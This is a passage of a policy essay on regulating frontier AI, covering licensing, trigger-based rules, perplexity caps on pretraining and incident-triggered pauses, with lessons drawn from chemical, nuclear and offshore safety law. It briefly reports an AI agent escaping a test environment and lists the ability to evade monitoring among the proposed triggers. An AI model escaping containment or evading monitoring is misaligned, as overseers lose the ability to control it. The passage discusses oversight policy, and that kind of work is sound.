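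Requiring a licence to enter the industry worked for nuclear power because no company yet owned a power station. Frontier AI companies are already in business, but regulators could still require approval before each new model is released. Under the 1984 chemical rules, a new site had to submit its safety report at least three months before it opened, while existing sites had more than four years. Chemical plants last for decades, so the later deadline for existing sites left most of the danger in place. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a rule that applied only to new models would soon cover nearly the whole frontier.

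Companies could try to avoid such a rule by presenting a new model as an update to an old one, so the licence would have to cover modifications. Modifications can themselves be dangerous, as the temporary pipe at Flixborough was. Licensing may also keep out new competitors, which is a good reason to apply it only to the most capable models.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a stated capability appears or a stated incident occurs. Chemical law works a little like this. A site whose stock of chlorine grows past 25 tonnes has to produce a safety report without Parliament having to vote again.

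Triggers could attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects humans to keep doing most AI research loses little by agreeing to strict rules that take effect only if that changes. Narayanan's case for resilience already includes such a condition.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested something similar. He proposed that AI companies agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and to have companies show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

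*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring evidence before each step is the basic idea of a safety case. But without somebody outside the companies to accept or reject the evidence, the companies would be assessing themselves.

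OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 every time, its perplexity is 20. A better model might have a perplexity of 10. A limit would forbid companies to train a model whose perplexity fell below a set value. One commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

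Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- Loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
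- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure than loss. METR had difficulty judging how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which suggests that companies and regulators would argue about whether a model had reached the trigger.

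The AI Futures Project supports a limit on pre-training perplexity but prefers other ways of slowing AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its measured perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

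They also worry about what they call overhang. While the limit holds, researchers will keep finding better training methods that nobody is allowed to use on a large scale. If a government then lifts the limit, or a company breaks it, capabilities could jump. The authors still think the delay is probably worthwhile, because it gives people more time and because a government might lift the limit gradually.

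A law should probably list several triggers and take effect when a model reaches any one of them. A company can disguise a model's perplexity, but it would find it much harder to hide the finished model's capabilities and the share of the company's research done by AI at the same time. The law would also have to name an outside body to decide whether a trigger had been met.

An incident can also be a trigger. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. A law could require the same pause and let a regulator decide when it ends. Such a law would give companies a reason not to look hard for incidents, so it would need strong reporting duties and penalties for concealment.

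The response to a trigger is easier to specify. The company would have to stop and wait until its safety case was accepted. On the same day as the OpenAI post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary version with a fixed wait. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is enough for a trained team to read a good safety case, but a government would need to have recruited that team beforehand.

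Rules that have not yet taken effect are also easy to cancel, as happened to many of EPA's after the explosion at West. Companies that have spent money complying with a rule have a reason to defend it, but few have done so before it takes effect. Writing the trigger into a statute would make cancellation harder.

### If the rules fit the wrong accident

People who prepare rules before an accident may prepare for the wrong one. The Atomic Energy Commission planned for a break in a large pipe, but the accident that happened involved a stuck valve and a confused crew. Britain's offshore rules were designed for structural collapse, but the worst disaster was a fire.

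The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the staff and powers to correct its rules after Three Mile Island, whereas Britain had to move offshore safety to another regulator and write a new kind of law after Piper Alpha.

Amending a regime also tends to be faster than creating one. The European Community took six years to pass its directive after Seveso, but amended it within about three years of Bhopal and two years of the Sandoz warehouse fire. Victoria changed its rules during the first round of assessments, when the regulator realised that six months left operators too little time to fix simple faults. Britain amended its 1992 offshore rules through four sets of regulations between 1995 and 1997, as IADC Lexicon's *The 1992 Regulations* records, and replaced the rules entirely in 2005 and again in 2015.

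A review clause can require the regulator to re-examine its rules at fixed intervals and after any serious incident. It won't necessarily make anyone more far-sighted, and it also gives opponents regular chances to weaken the rules.

Even two years is a long time in AI, so a regulator should be able to change some parts of the regime without new legislation. The tests a company has to run will need frequent revision and belong in guidance or licence conditions, which a regulator could change in weeks. From the start, the statute can include the duty to make a safety case and the power to stop a dangerous activity, because neither depends on predicting the accident correctly.
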